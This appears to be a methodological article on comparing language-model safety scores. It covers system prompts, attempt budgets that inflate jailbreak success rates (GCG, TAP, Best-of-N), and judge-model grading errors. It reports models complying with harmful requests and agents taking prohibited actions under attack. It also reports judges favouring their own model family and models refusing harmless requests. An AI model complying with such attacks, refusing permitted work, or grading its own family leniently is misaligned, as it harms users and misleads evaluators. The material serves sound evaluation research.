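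These faults would often push a safety score the other way, because an empty reply to a harmful request looks like good behaviour, while an empty reply to a science question is marked wrong. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests, but its provider returns nothing for a random quarter of all the requests. If the judge counts the blanks as safe, the measured attack success rate is 15%. A careful tester would separate failed replies from refusals and resend the failed requests.

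Output limits raise a similar problem, since harmful detail may come late in a reply. A model that begins with a long preamble will look safer under a short limit than one that answers immediately, even if both eventually give the same harmful detail. Beyer and colleagues found no consistent standard in the literature. Some researchers fix how many tokens the model may write, and others fix how many the judge reads. Beyer and colleagues prefer to judge the whole reply, since that is what a user sees.

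Closed models have fewer hosts, but a provider may add its own filters. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, asked 19 models to help with 141 protein-design tasks and found that Anthropic's models refused far more often than the rest. In a follow-up test, a filter in Anthropic's programming interface caused most of the Claude models' refusals. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the high refusal rate to the route they used to reach the models. The same model might refuse less often through a route with a different filter, so a table of these results should name the service as well as the model.

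Default settings also vary between testing programs. Epoch AI compared four programs that run GPQA-Diamond and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on one model, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was within the ordinary variation between runs. The programs also differ in their system prompts. Two send none, and a third sends every model a sentence saying that it is a helpful assistant. The fourth, from OpenAI, sends that sentence to some GPT models, a much longer text to two Claude models and nothing to reasoning models.

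### A common system prompt, none, or each vendor's own

OpenAI's program raises the question of which system prompt to use, if any. Anyone comparing models has to choose between giving them all the same system prompt, giving them none, and giving each one the prompt its vendor uses. The choice matters because system prompts strongly affect how readily a model refuses.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated that readiness from a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They gave 13 models the same requests under many system prompts. Some prompts stressed answering and some stressed refusing, and others had aims such as asking for clarification. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ converts each share into a position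 on the normal curve, and the two quantities are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower $c$ means the model refuses more requests of both kinds. All 13 models had a lower $c$ when prompts stressed refusing than when they stressed answering, with averages of 0.30 and 0.55. The effects on $d'$ were smaller and varied by model.

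For example, a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, which is close to the average, refuses 74% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones at a $c$ of 0.55. At a $c$ of 0.30, it refuses 82% and 7%. The system prompt has cut the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse from 26% to 18%, without making the model better at recognising them. The evidence is mostly about open models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three leading closed models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

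So the three policies can easily produce three different rankings. In this invented example, each percentage is the share of harmful requests the model complies with.

| System prompt | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | How safe is the bare model? | 10% | 6% |
| The same for both | Which is safer when an operator gives both the same instructions? | 5% | 5% |
| Each vendor's own | Which product is safer as sold? | 2% | 4% |

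The two results are compatible. A software company that builds on the bare model should prefer B, and a parent choosing a chatbot should prefer A.

**No system prompt.** Testers can send no system prompt to avoid adding anything that might suit one model better than another, and to show what a developer gets by connecting to a model without writing any instructions. Epoch AI runs its own capability tests this way. But some models still receive a system prompt. Zahran and colleagues note that the templates for IBM's Granite and for Mistral's model insert a default system message, including the date, when the tester supplies nothing. Some developers also recommend a system prompt, so leaving it out tests the model in a condition they advise against. Beyer and colleagues drew this lesson from their 47% result.

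**Giving every model the same system prompt** is the natural choice for a controlled comparison, because differences in the results then can't come from different instructions. Weidener and colleagues told all 19 models that they were "a helpful computational biology research assistant". They had considered using no system prompt, but in pilot runs this made the models differ more on harmless requests, which would have made the effect of biological risk harder to see. That is a good reason in a study of risk levels, but a weaker one in a ranking of models, where those differences may be part of what the tester wants to measure. They also rejected a prompt that mentioned biosafety expertise, because it might have made the models more permissive.

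The same system prompt can affect two models very differently, just as the same wording of a request can. Weidener and colleagues checked this on five models and 36 of their prompts, with four alternatives that ranged from no system prompt to an instruction to refuse when in doubt. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because of the strict instruction. The ranking of providers stayed the same, but the gap between either Claude model and the model whose rate changed most shifted by at least 80 points. A single common prompt may therefore rank models correctly but give a poor estimate of the gaps between them. *AdversariaLLM* warns that models that learned their safety behaviour with one system message may behave less cautiously under another.

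**Each vendor's own system prompt.** People use a chatbot with the vendor's instructions and filters in place. If the claim is about their safety, the test should include these too, preferably through the same app or website. Vendors also deserve credit for writing good instructions. The drawback is that nobody can tell how much of the result is due to the model. Suppose model A separates harmful from harmless requests better than model B, with a $d'$ of 2.6 against 2.2, but A's vendor encourages answering and B's encourages refusing. With the two values of $c$ above, B refuses 79% of harmful requests and A refuses 77%, so B looks slightly safer. But B also refuses 8% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for A. An operator who replaced both prompts with its own would probably find A the better model.

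Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for tests of AI agents, where software gives the model its instructions and tools. It considers a standard set-up usually enough to compare models, but recommends using the leading commercial products to find out what AI can do at its best.

For a claim that one *model* is safer than another, a common system prompt is the best starting point, provided the tester tries several and reports the result for each. Adding a run with no system prompt takes little extra work and shows whether the models' safety ranking depends on having one. A claim about *products* requires testing each with its vendor's own set-up. A tester who runs one model with its vendor's safety instructions and the other with none can support neither kind of claim, however closely the requests match.

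## Equal numbers of attempts

Even when a tester gives two models exactly the same requests, system prompts and settings, one can look far worse because the tester asked it more often. The *attempt budget* is how many tries, or how much computing or money, a test may spend on each request or model. A success rate has no clear meaning unless the tester states this budget. An attack success rate of 18% could come from a model that complies with 18% of requests when asked once, or from one that complies 2% of the time but was given each request ten times.

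### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a model complies with a request with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries don't affect one another. It refuses a single try with probability $1-p$. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so it refuses $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. In every other case it complies at least once:

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

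At 2% per try, ten tries give $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. A 1% rate becomes roughly 60% in 90 tries, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate, and 98% in 392. The model hasn't changed at all. (Grading mistakes pile up in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a perfectly safe model also scores 98% in 392 tries.)

The formula also shows that a run of refusals is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. If a model refuses the same request 50 times in a row, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is 5.8%, the solution to $(1-p)^{50} = 0.05$. At that rate, someone with 392 tries would almost certainly succeed.

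Real requests differ in difficulty, so each one has its own rate $p_i$. The score for $n$ requests with $k$ tries each is then an average:

$$\text{rate}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose model A has a 2% chance of complying with each request on each try, while model B always complies with 2% of the requests and never with the rest. Both score 2% on one try, but on ten tries A scores about 18% and B still scores 2%. Converting a one-try score into a ten-try score therefore requires knowing how the failures are spread over the requests. When the rates differ between requests, putting the average rate p into the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^k overestimates the score for any number of tries k greater than one.

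### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a framework for deciding when two success rates are comparable. Each rate estimates a quantity defined by the distribution of harmful requests, the criterion for success, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. The tester also has to specify how to combine the results of several attempts at a request into one result.

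A comparison must meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* requires that comparing the two target quantities makes sense for the claim in question. *Measurement validity* requires that each score accurately measures its target quantity.

Using the same procedure for two models doesn't make the comparison fair if one of them trained on the test questions. A fair comparison also doesn't always require identical procedures. For example, a team that measures toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxicity but different test material for each language.

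Testers also use the name "attack success rate" with different counting rules. Suppose a tester tries five rewordings of ten requests, and each rewording works on a different pair of requests. The rate is 100% if a request counts when any rewording works, but 20% if the tester reports only the single best rewording. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers use the label "Top-1" for both rules, that definitions are often ambiguous, and that the code released with a paper often leaves out the calculation.

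### A published 89% against 31%

The framework's main worked example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attack methods on Llama-2-13B-chat. They reported success rates of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

The two methods did not get the same number of chances. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers collected eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, which makes 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge graded that. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request, but the judge graded only one response at the end. The 89% therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, and the 31% how often a single response does. (The scoring model could have missed a success, but when Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge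 choose instead, the rate rose only modestly.)

Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest crediting GCG with the best of 392 of its 500 intermediate prompts. That would equalise the number of responses but not the amount of computing, because GCG also does a lot of work between prompts.

To measure how much repetition contributes by itself, they then sent the study's 100 requests to the model 49 times under each of the 49 settings, and also tested some higher temperatures. The one-response success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up to a large chance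 over 49 tries. Most of the vulnerability that the original study had attributed to particular settings came from counting the best of many responses. On the smaller Llama-2-7B-chat, the one-response rate rose more clearly with temperature.

Giving two models 49 attempts each does not guarantee an equal test. If one runs at a temperature of 0, most of its attempts are near copies of the first.

A second rerun used 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues that compared 17 attack methods on eight models. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request, unmodified, to Llama-2-7B-chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best attack method in the original study had reached 88% (±4 points) on this model, also with about 50 chances per request, and many of the other methods had stayed below 60%.

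Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the 83% and the 88% came from different judges and so aren't directly comparable, although they expect the judges to agree on most responses. The temperature was also unusually high, and some of the 160 requests ask for harmless help, which probably raises both figures. Even so, the rerun makes the best method's advantage look much smaller. The original study compared the 88% with a baseline of 31%, from sending each plain request once, which is a gain of 57 points. The gain over 50 plain repeats is only about 5 points. Anyone who credits a method with its best result in $k$ tries should also report the best result from $k$ plain repeats.

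### How much repeated runs differ

Those experiments used Llama 2 models, which are now old. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four newer small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got responses with different labels.

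Part of that comes from mixing temperatures and part from the three-way labels. Among five runs at the same temperature, the label changed for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at 1.0, averaged over the models. When Larsen merged partial help with compliance, the share of requests that changed label anywhere in the 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging partial help with refusal instead lowered the share to 11.4%. The judge caused some of the remaining changes by labelling identical responses differently.

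For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs on 92.5% of requests, and the majority label of ten runs matched it on 97.8%. The second figure is slightly inflated because those ten runs are half of the 20 used for comparison. With the temperature fixed at 0, one run matched the majority label of five runs on 98.7% of requests.

As with changes of date, verdicts on individual requests can change without changing the total much. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran its tests without random sampling, and between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts still changed. These changes nearly cancelled out, and one of its summary measures moved by only 0.01 to 0.06.

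Extra tries have a different effect if one success is enough to count, because then the changes can't cancel. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) measured this in *BLINDSPOT* on 13 models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Each test configuration pairs a workplace scenario with a type of attack. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of configurations in which the agent did something prohibited at least once. The last column gives the simple formula's prediction for ten runs if every configuration had the same failure rate.

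| Model | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Formula, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 22 | 28 | 35 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 35 | 42 | 51 | 93 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59 | 74 | 81 | 87 | over 99 |

Failures grow much more slowly than the formula predicts, so they must be concentrated in certain configurations. The real models lie between model A and model B in the earlier example. All 13 models keep the same order from one run to ten, apart from a tie at five, but the size of the differences between them is less stable. GPT-4o fails in nearly eight times as many configurations as GPT-5.6 Sol on one run, but in fewer than five times as many on ten. Over the same range, the gap between them doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points.

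The length of each attempt also matters. BLINDSPOT's conversations last 14.7 turns on average. GPT-4o took a prohibited action in 5% of conversations when Asif and colleagues stopped them after one turn, and in 22% when they let the conversations finish. Ten one-turn attempts are therefore not equivalent to one ten-turn conversation, even though both send ten messages.

Some testers save attack prompts that worked and use them again. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) open with a saved prompt that worked in only 5 of 10 attempts, although the method that produced it had a published success rate of 80%. Both figures can be correct, because the 80% was measured on a different model and is the share of requests for which the method found a working prompt, not how often that prompt works when reused.

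As in the experiment with changed dates, some decline is inevitable when testers retest only the prompts that succeeded. Suppose half of a set of prompts work 80% of the time and half work 20%. In one pass, 50% of the prompts succeed. Those prompts will succeed only 68% of the time in a second pass, because some of them succeeded by chance the first time.

Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting an attack as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict $k$ times out of $k$. Raising $k$ from one to ten cut success rates by 12 to 24 points and left the order of the attack methods unchanged. But the drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so they attribute it to randomness in the judge, and it isn't evidence that the target models were changing their behaviour.

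An all-or-nothing rule would be very strict if applied to the target model's replies. An attack that works 90% of the time succeeds in all ten attempts only 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} = 0.35$. For a request with $p = 50\%$ and ten tries, the chance of at least one success is 99.9%, the average success rate is 50%, and the chance of ten successes is 0.1%. The all-or-nothing rule measures how dependable a method is for an attacker. The chance of at least one success is more relevant to someone worried about dangerous information getting out, because one answer may be enough.

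Repeated runs can also show how rarely a model refuses the request it handles worst. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) start with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1, for each request's refusal rate. After $r$ refusals in $n$ tries, the distribution's parameters change from $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to $\alpha + r$ and $\beta + n - r$. They combined these distributions for 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o-mini and estimated a 0.9 probability that the model refuses at least one of the requests less than 2% of the time. A single run would have recorded that request as one failure, the same as a request the model usually refuses but happened to answer that time.

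### Which budget to hold equal

The simplest rule is to give every attack the same number of tries. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for counting calls to the target model, because every attack through a chat window or programming interface has to make them and anyone running the test can count them. Providers also limit calls and may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests, so real attackers can make only a limited number. The rule therefore suits hosted models. But it counts a call the same whether the attack first did a great deal of work on another model or simply asked again.

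Even when every attack gets the same number of attempts, that number can change which one scores higher. He and colleagues tested two attack methods, TAP and Best-of-N, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 200 requests. With five calls per request, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. If the scores are treated as independent samples, TAP's lead is well over three standard errors and Best-of-N's is just under two.

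A total budget for each model creates another problem, because a tester can spend it unevenly across requests. Kher and colleagues run whichever request they expect to reduce their uncertainty most, which often saves runs when testing a single model. If they chose requests separately for two models, one model could get more runs than the other on some requests, and the gap between their results would partly reflect that difference. They therefore choose each request jointly for both models. In a simulation with one run for every two requests, this method identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for working through the requests in turn.

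**Equal computing** makes more sense for open models, because an attacker can run them without anyone counting the calls. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out that under a ten-try budget, the attack success rate is 100% both for a model that complies on the first try and for one that complies on the tenth. They add up the arithmetic operations an attack uses and report how many it takes on average to succeed on half the requests. Within ten tries, one attack reached 99% success on the smallest version of the open model Qwen2.5 and 94% on the largest, but it needed 2.8 times as much computing on the largest to succeed on half the requests. For GCG, another attack, the difference was 20-fold.

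These ratios can mislead because the count includes the computation used to run the target model. The largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so much of the 20-fold difference would exist even if attacks on both succeeded after the same number of steps. The count also includes running the judge, which a real attacker may not need. Outsiders generally can't calculate the count for closed models, because their developers don't publish the necessary details.

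Comparing models at **equal cost** measures deterrence, or whether an attack is worth the money. Suppose model A complies with 1% of tries at 1 cent each, while model B complies with 2% at 5 cents each. With 20 tries on each model, an attacker succeeds 18% of the time on A and 33% on B. With a dollar to spend on each, the attacker gets 100 tries on A and succeeds 63% of the time, but gets only 20 tries on B and succeeds 33% of the time. Model A is therefore cheaper to attack, even though it complies less often per try. A price cut would change the equal-cost result, so this comparison suits decisions about a particular product at a particular time. Some testers also include the cost of the whole search for a working attack.

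As a compromise, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each attack's original published budget and plots success against the average number of tokens per query, on the grounds that a common limit could distort how a method is supposed to work. This is reasonable for checking whether published attacks reproduce, but less useful for ranking them, since a reader still has to decide how much extra success justifies the extra tokens.

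**A curve over budgets** avoids having to choose one number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found the same kind of reversal as He and colleagues on GPT-4.1-mini, with methods that trailed at one try overtaking others at many. Running thousands of tries is expensive, so the paper estimates the far end of the curve from a smaller sample. If the requests' success rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the share of requests that have never succeeded after $k$ tries falls roughly in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$ when $k$ is large. With $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as many tries halve that share. Monteuuis and colleagues describe using the approach to predict results at 1,000 tries from 100. But the prediction depends heavily on requests with very low success rates, which are hard to estimate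 from 100 tries.

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the budgets before the test, so that nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards, and reporting both per-try and cumulative rates with confidence intervals. The report should also explain what happens after an early success and how varied the tries were, because ten near-identical prompts are a much weaker test than ten varied ones.

For most claims that one model is safer than another, a curve over equal numbers of attempts is the best choice, with computing or cost reported beside it. The curve should cover the budgets relevant to the claim, such as a handful of attempts for an ordinary user and hundreds or more for someone with a script. The tester should also draw a separate curve for each of several attack methods, because results under one attack may not hold under another. He and colleagues found that Best-of-N, with 100 calls per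 request, succeeded on 54.5% of requests to GPT-4o, and on 71.0% and 92.0% for OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. With TAP and the same number of calls, GPT-4o had the highest rate of the three, at 85.0% against 22.5% and 58.0%.

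## Using the same judge does not guarantee equal grading

Two models' scores can fail to be comparable even when the requests, set-up and number of tries are the same. This happens when the judge makes more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, on one model's replies than on the other's.

A judge can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags. If a model's true rate of harmful replies is $\alpha$, the judge rightly flags a share $\mathrm{TPR} \times \alpha$ of all its replies and wrongly flags a share $\mathrm{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$. The expected score is the sum:

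$$\text{score} = \mathrm{TPR} \times \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time. The judge is right about 80% of each model's replies, yet the scores come out at 46% and 60%. Only one pair of error rates fits each score:

$$S_A = 0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 46\%$$

$$S_B = 0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 60\%$$

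The judge misses 24% of A's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For B, it misses only 10% but wrongly flags 30%. These differences in grading account for the whole 14-point gap between the measured rates of harmful replies. A tester who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would not notice them, because the judge is wrong on 20% of the replies in both cases.

If the error rates are the same for both models, the expected gap between their scores is

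$$S_A - S_B = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A - \alpha_B)$$

If a judge does better than chance and has the same error rates on every model, it keeps the models in the right order but shrinks the gap between them. Even a fairly poor judge can therefore be used to rank models, but not to state how often a model fails, especially if that model is very safe. For example, if the true failure rate is 1% and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the measured failure rate is 5.9%, and most of the flagged replies are harmless.

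Unequal errors occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that two different judges often mistook a particular way Claude 2.1 responded safely for compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

Beyer and colleagues found a comparison whose conclusion depended on whether people or an automated judge did the grading. Guan and colleagues had compared OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to the automated judge, o1 responded safely to about 88% and Claude to 79%, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). When people did the grading, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38). If people and the judge graded the same replies, the judge must have wrongly flagged at least 5% of o1's safe replies and at least 12% of Claude's.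 Beyer and colleagues had to read the automated scores off a chart. They still consider the original paper's overall findings sound because it also used larger internal tests.

### Two judges on five million replies

Beyer and colleagues also ran a much larger comparison of two widely used judges, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that comes with HarmBench and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that comes with the StrongREJECT benchmark. They ran 10 attack methods against 25 models, using 300 HarmBench requests, and had both judges grade all 5,269,564 replies.

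The StrongREJECT judge consistently gave lower attack success rates, as its stricter definition of success would suggest. The difference varied, reaching 24 points for some models and 25 for some attacks, so it could affect rankings in a way that a constant difference would not. It varied considerably even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B.

Beyer and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge can change rankings as well as scores, but they report how much the judges disagreed for each model and attack, not how many rankings changed. Where the judges disagree, at least one is wrong by any single standard, but without human grades for these replies, the experiment can't show which. Because a request counted as a success if any of the many attempts on it worked, a small difference between the judges on single replies could become a large one in the totals.

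### Twelve wordings of one set of instructions

The wording of a judge model's instructions also affects its grading. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, April 2026) tested twelve versions. All twelve defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in question. They differed in whether they told the judge to assess a reply claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave it an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

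Zhang collected one reply from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same replies under every version, for a total of 28,812 verdicts. The table shows the lowest and highest percentage of replies that Claude graded as harmful, and each model's place in the ranking (1 is the safest, ignoring ties).

| Target model | Lowest | Highest | Places |
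|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 3–4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 3–5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 4–5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 6 |

DeepSeek V3's rate varied by 24.2 points. Most of that came from the prompt's wording rather than the persona or the claim-by-claim method, since the rate varied by as much as 20.1 points across three wordings that kept both the same. The strictest wordings mostly came from one set, whose persona versions called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while another set used "expert in AI safety assessment".

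The ranking changed far less than the rates. Only two of the 15 pairs of models swapped places, both involving Claude Sonnet 4.6, and never by more than 2 points. Zhang gives an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89, which means that slightly less than one pair in 15 changed order between two wordings on average. The middle of the table looked less stable when the requests were resampled, with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changing order between wordings in 84% of the resamples. Even MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 did so in about half, so MiniMax's first place is less secure than it appears in the table.

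Comparing scores from two tests can be misleading if they used the same judge model with different instructions. DeepSeek V3 was less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under all twelve wordings of the instructions, but it looks much safer when its score under its most lenient wording (13.3%) is compared with Claude's score under its strictest (21.9%).

Much of the shift came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the test. Their harmful rate shifted by 39.6 points, enough to move the total by about 10 points. No other category shifted by more than 5.4 points, and cybercrime shifted by 3.5. The overall shift is therefore a poor guide to how wording affects a test of, say, help with chemical weapons. Zhang had no human grades to show which wording is right, and one of the six target models was also the judge.

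Zhang also split the twelve versions among three judge models and found less agreement on the ranking (a tau of 0.74). GLM-5 was the harshest judge, but it received all the wordings from the set that had been strictest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so those wordings may partly explain its harshness.

### Why a judge may favour its own family

A judge may also grade replies from its own model family more leniently, and one likely reason is familiarity. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models choose between pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own answers. On average, judges assigned tokens from their own family about twice the probability they assigned tokens from other families. Controlling for this predictability weakened the link between family and preference by 61%. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that familiarity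 causes the preference.

A judge may often pick its own family's answers because they are better. To separate this from bias, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Hiding the models' names doesn't solve the problem, because the text can still be familiar to the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding names removed only about 8% of the bias.

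Both studies asked which answer was better, not whether a reply was harmful. The evidence from safety tests is mixed. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted part of a patient's message and checked whether models noticed the gap or answered confidently anyway. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated itself overconfident in 14% of cases and ranked second of four models. When judges from the three other providers graded the same replies, its rate was 30% and it ranked third, close to last.

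Some of that 16-point difference comes from general leniency, because GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models. After Afrasyab adjusted for this, about 10 points remained. Each model had only 50 replies, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.5's preference includes zero.

General leniency and family preference can look alike, but they affect a ranking differently. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compared two judges with human graders. GPT-4o scored GPT-5 too high by 0.85 points on average but scored the open models accurately or too strictly, which would raise GPT-5's rank. Gemini 3 scored every model too high, by between 0.36 and 1.08 points, which changes the order only where the inflation is uneven. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety, a Gemini judge gave its own replies 4.14 on average, while the two other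 judges gave them 3.16. The Gemini judge also flagged far fewer failures overall, so part of that gap is probably general leniency.

Other tests found little or no preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. *AURA-Eval* (2026) used a panel of three judges, and for four models it replaced the judge from the model's own company with one from DeepSeek. The share of replies rated safe changed by at most 2 points, which could be due to chance. A panel dilutes any one member's preference, though, so this result is weaker evidence about lone judges than about panels. Family preference is a good reason not to let a company's model be the sole judge of that company's products, but it does little to justify dismissing a large gap that judges from several companies agree on.

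### False alarms over many attempts

The formula for at least one success in many tries applies to a judge's false alarms as well. Suppose models A and B never produce anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of A's replies and 1% of B's. On one attempt the scores are 0.1% and 1%. If the mistakes are independent, 100 attempts per request give

$$1 - 0.999^{100} = 9.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.99^{100} = 63.4\%$$

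Equal budgets don't help here. They turn a difference in grading that nobody would notice into a gap of 54 points.

For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran five attack methods on four open models and kept the replies that the StrongREJECT judge flagged as harmful. People then graded 6,642 of these replies and agreed that only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper's text attaches its two percentages to the wrong counts.) In one comparison, Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 attempts on a request, had the highest success rate of the attacks, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful.

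That correction is rough because, if the judge flags five replies to one request, the chance that at least one is harmful may be much higher than the precision for a single reply. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

The title comes from a second result. The researchers gave four other judges equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies from this collection, and their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. But one judge had already labeled all of these replies harmful. The collection therefore leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test and are easy to grade, so the result doesn't mean that judges are generally no better than chance. The result does show that accuracy depends on the target model. For requests sent without any attack, the HarmBench judge correctly graded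 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from a larger Gemma model.

### Checking and correcting a judge

The most direct remedy is to have people grade a sample of replies from each target model. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 by hand for any new attack or defence. That is enough to reveal large grading errors but not to settle a close comparison. If 20 of the 100 replies are harmful and the judge catches 18, its estimated TPR is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 97%. The sample must also include replies the judge marked safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only flagged replies, so it can't show how many harmful ones the judge missed.

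Human graders also make mistakes and disagree. Two independent clinicians in Afrasyab's study rated 52% and 70% of the same 50 replies as suitably cautious, and agreed on only 74% of them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if testers treat human grades as the truth, the judge's estimated error rates only measure how often it disagrees with those particular people.

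With error rates in hand, testers can correct the score. Solving the first formula for the true rate gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{score} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the example of Chouldechova and colleagues, this gives (46 − 16)/60 for one model and (60 − 30)/60 for the other, or 50% for both. But the correction has to use each model's own error rates. If a tester averaged them, giving a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%, the corrected results would be 38% and 62%. The false gap would grow from 14 points to 23, and the correction would make it look more credible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks testers to justify using the same error rates for different models, and warns that a small leftover bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

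Correction also adds uncertainty. Dividing by 0.6 would make the margin of error two-thirds larger even if the error rates were known exactly, which they never are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals that allow for chance in both the test and the human-graded sample. For tests of whether a model meets a fixed limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the score. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, a true failure rate of 5% corresponds to a measured rate of 7.35%, so a tester applying a 5% limit would compare the score with 7.35%.

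Using a panel of judges reduces the influence of any single judge. In Afrasyab's study, the ranking of the four models stayed the same whichever judge was left out. The choice of judges still matters, though. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on the panel altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

A panel can't remove a mistake that its members share. In 31 of Afrasyab's cases, all four judges called the reply suitably cautious, but the stricter clinician agreed in only 74% of them. Accepting a reply when at least two of the four judges approved it matched that clinician less well than the best single judge did, though the sample is too small to be conclusive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Human checks are therefore still needed when a panel agrees.

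Publishing a record of the judge's behaviour lets readers weigh these problems. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report a judge's performance separately for each target model and attack method. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) adds that a score also depends on the threshold testers set for harm and how they handle disputed replies.

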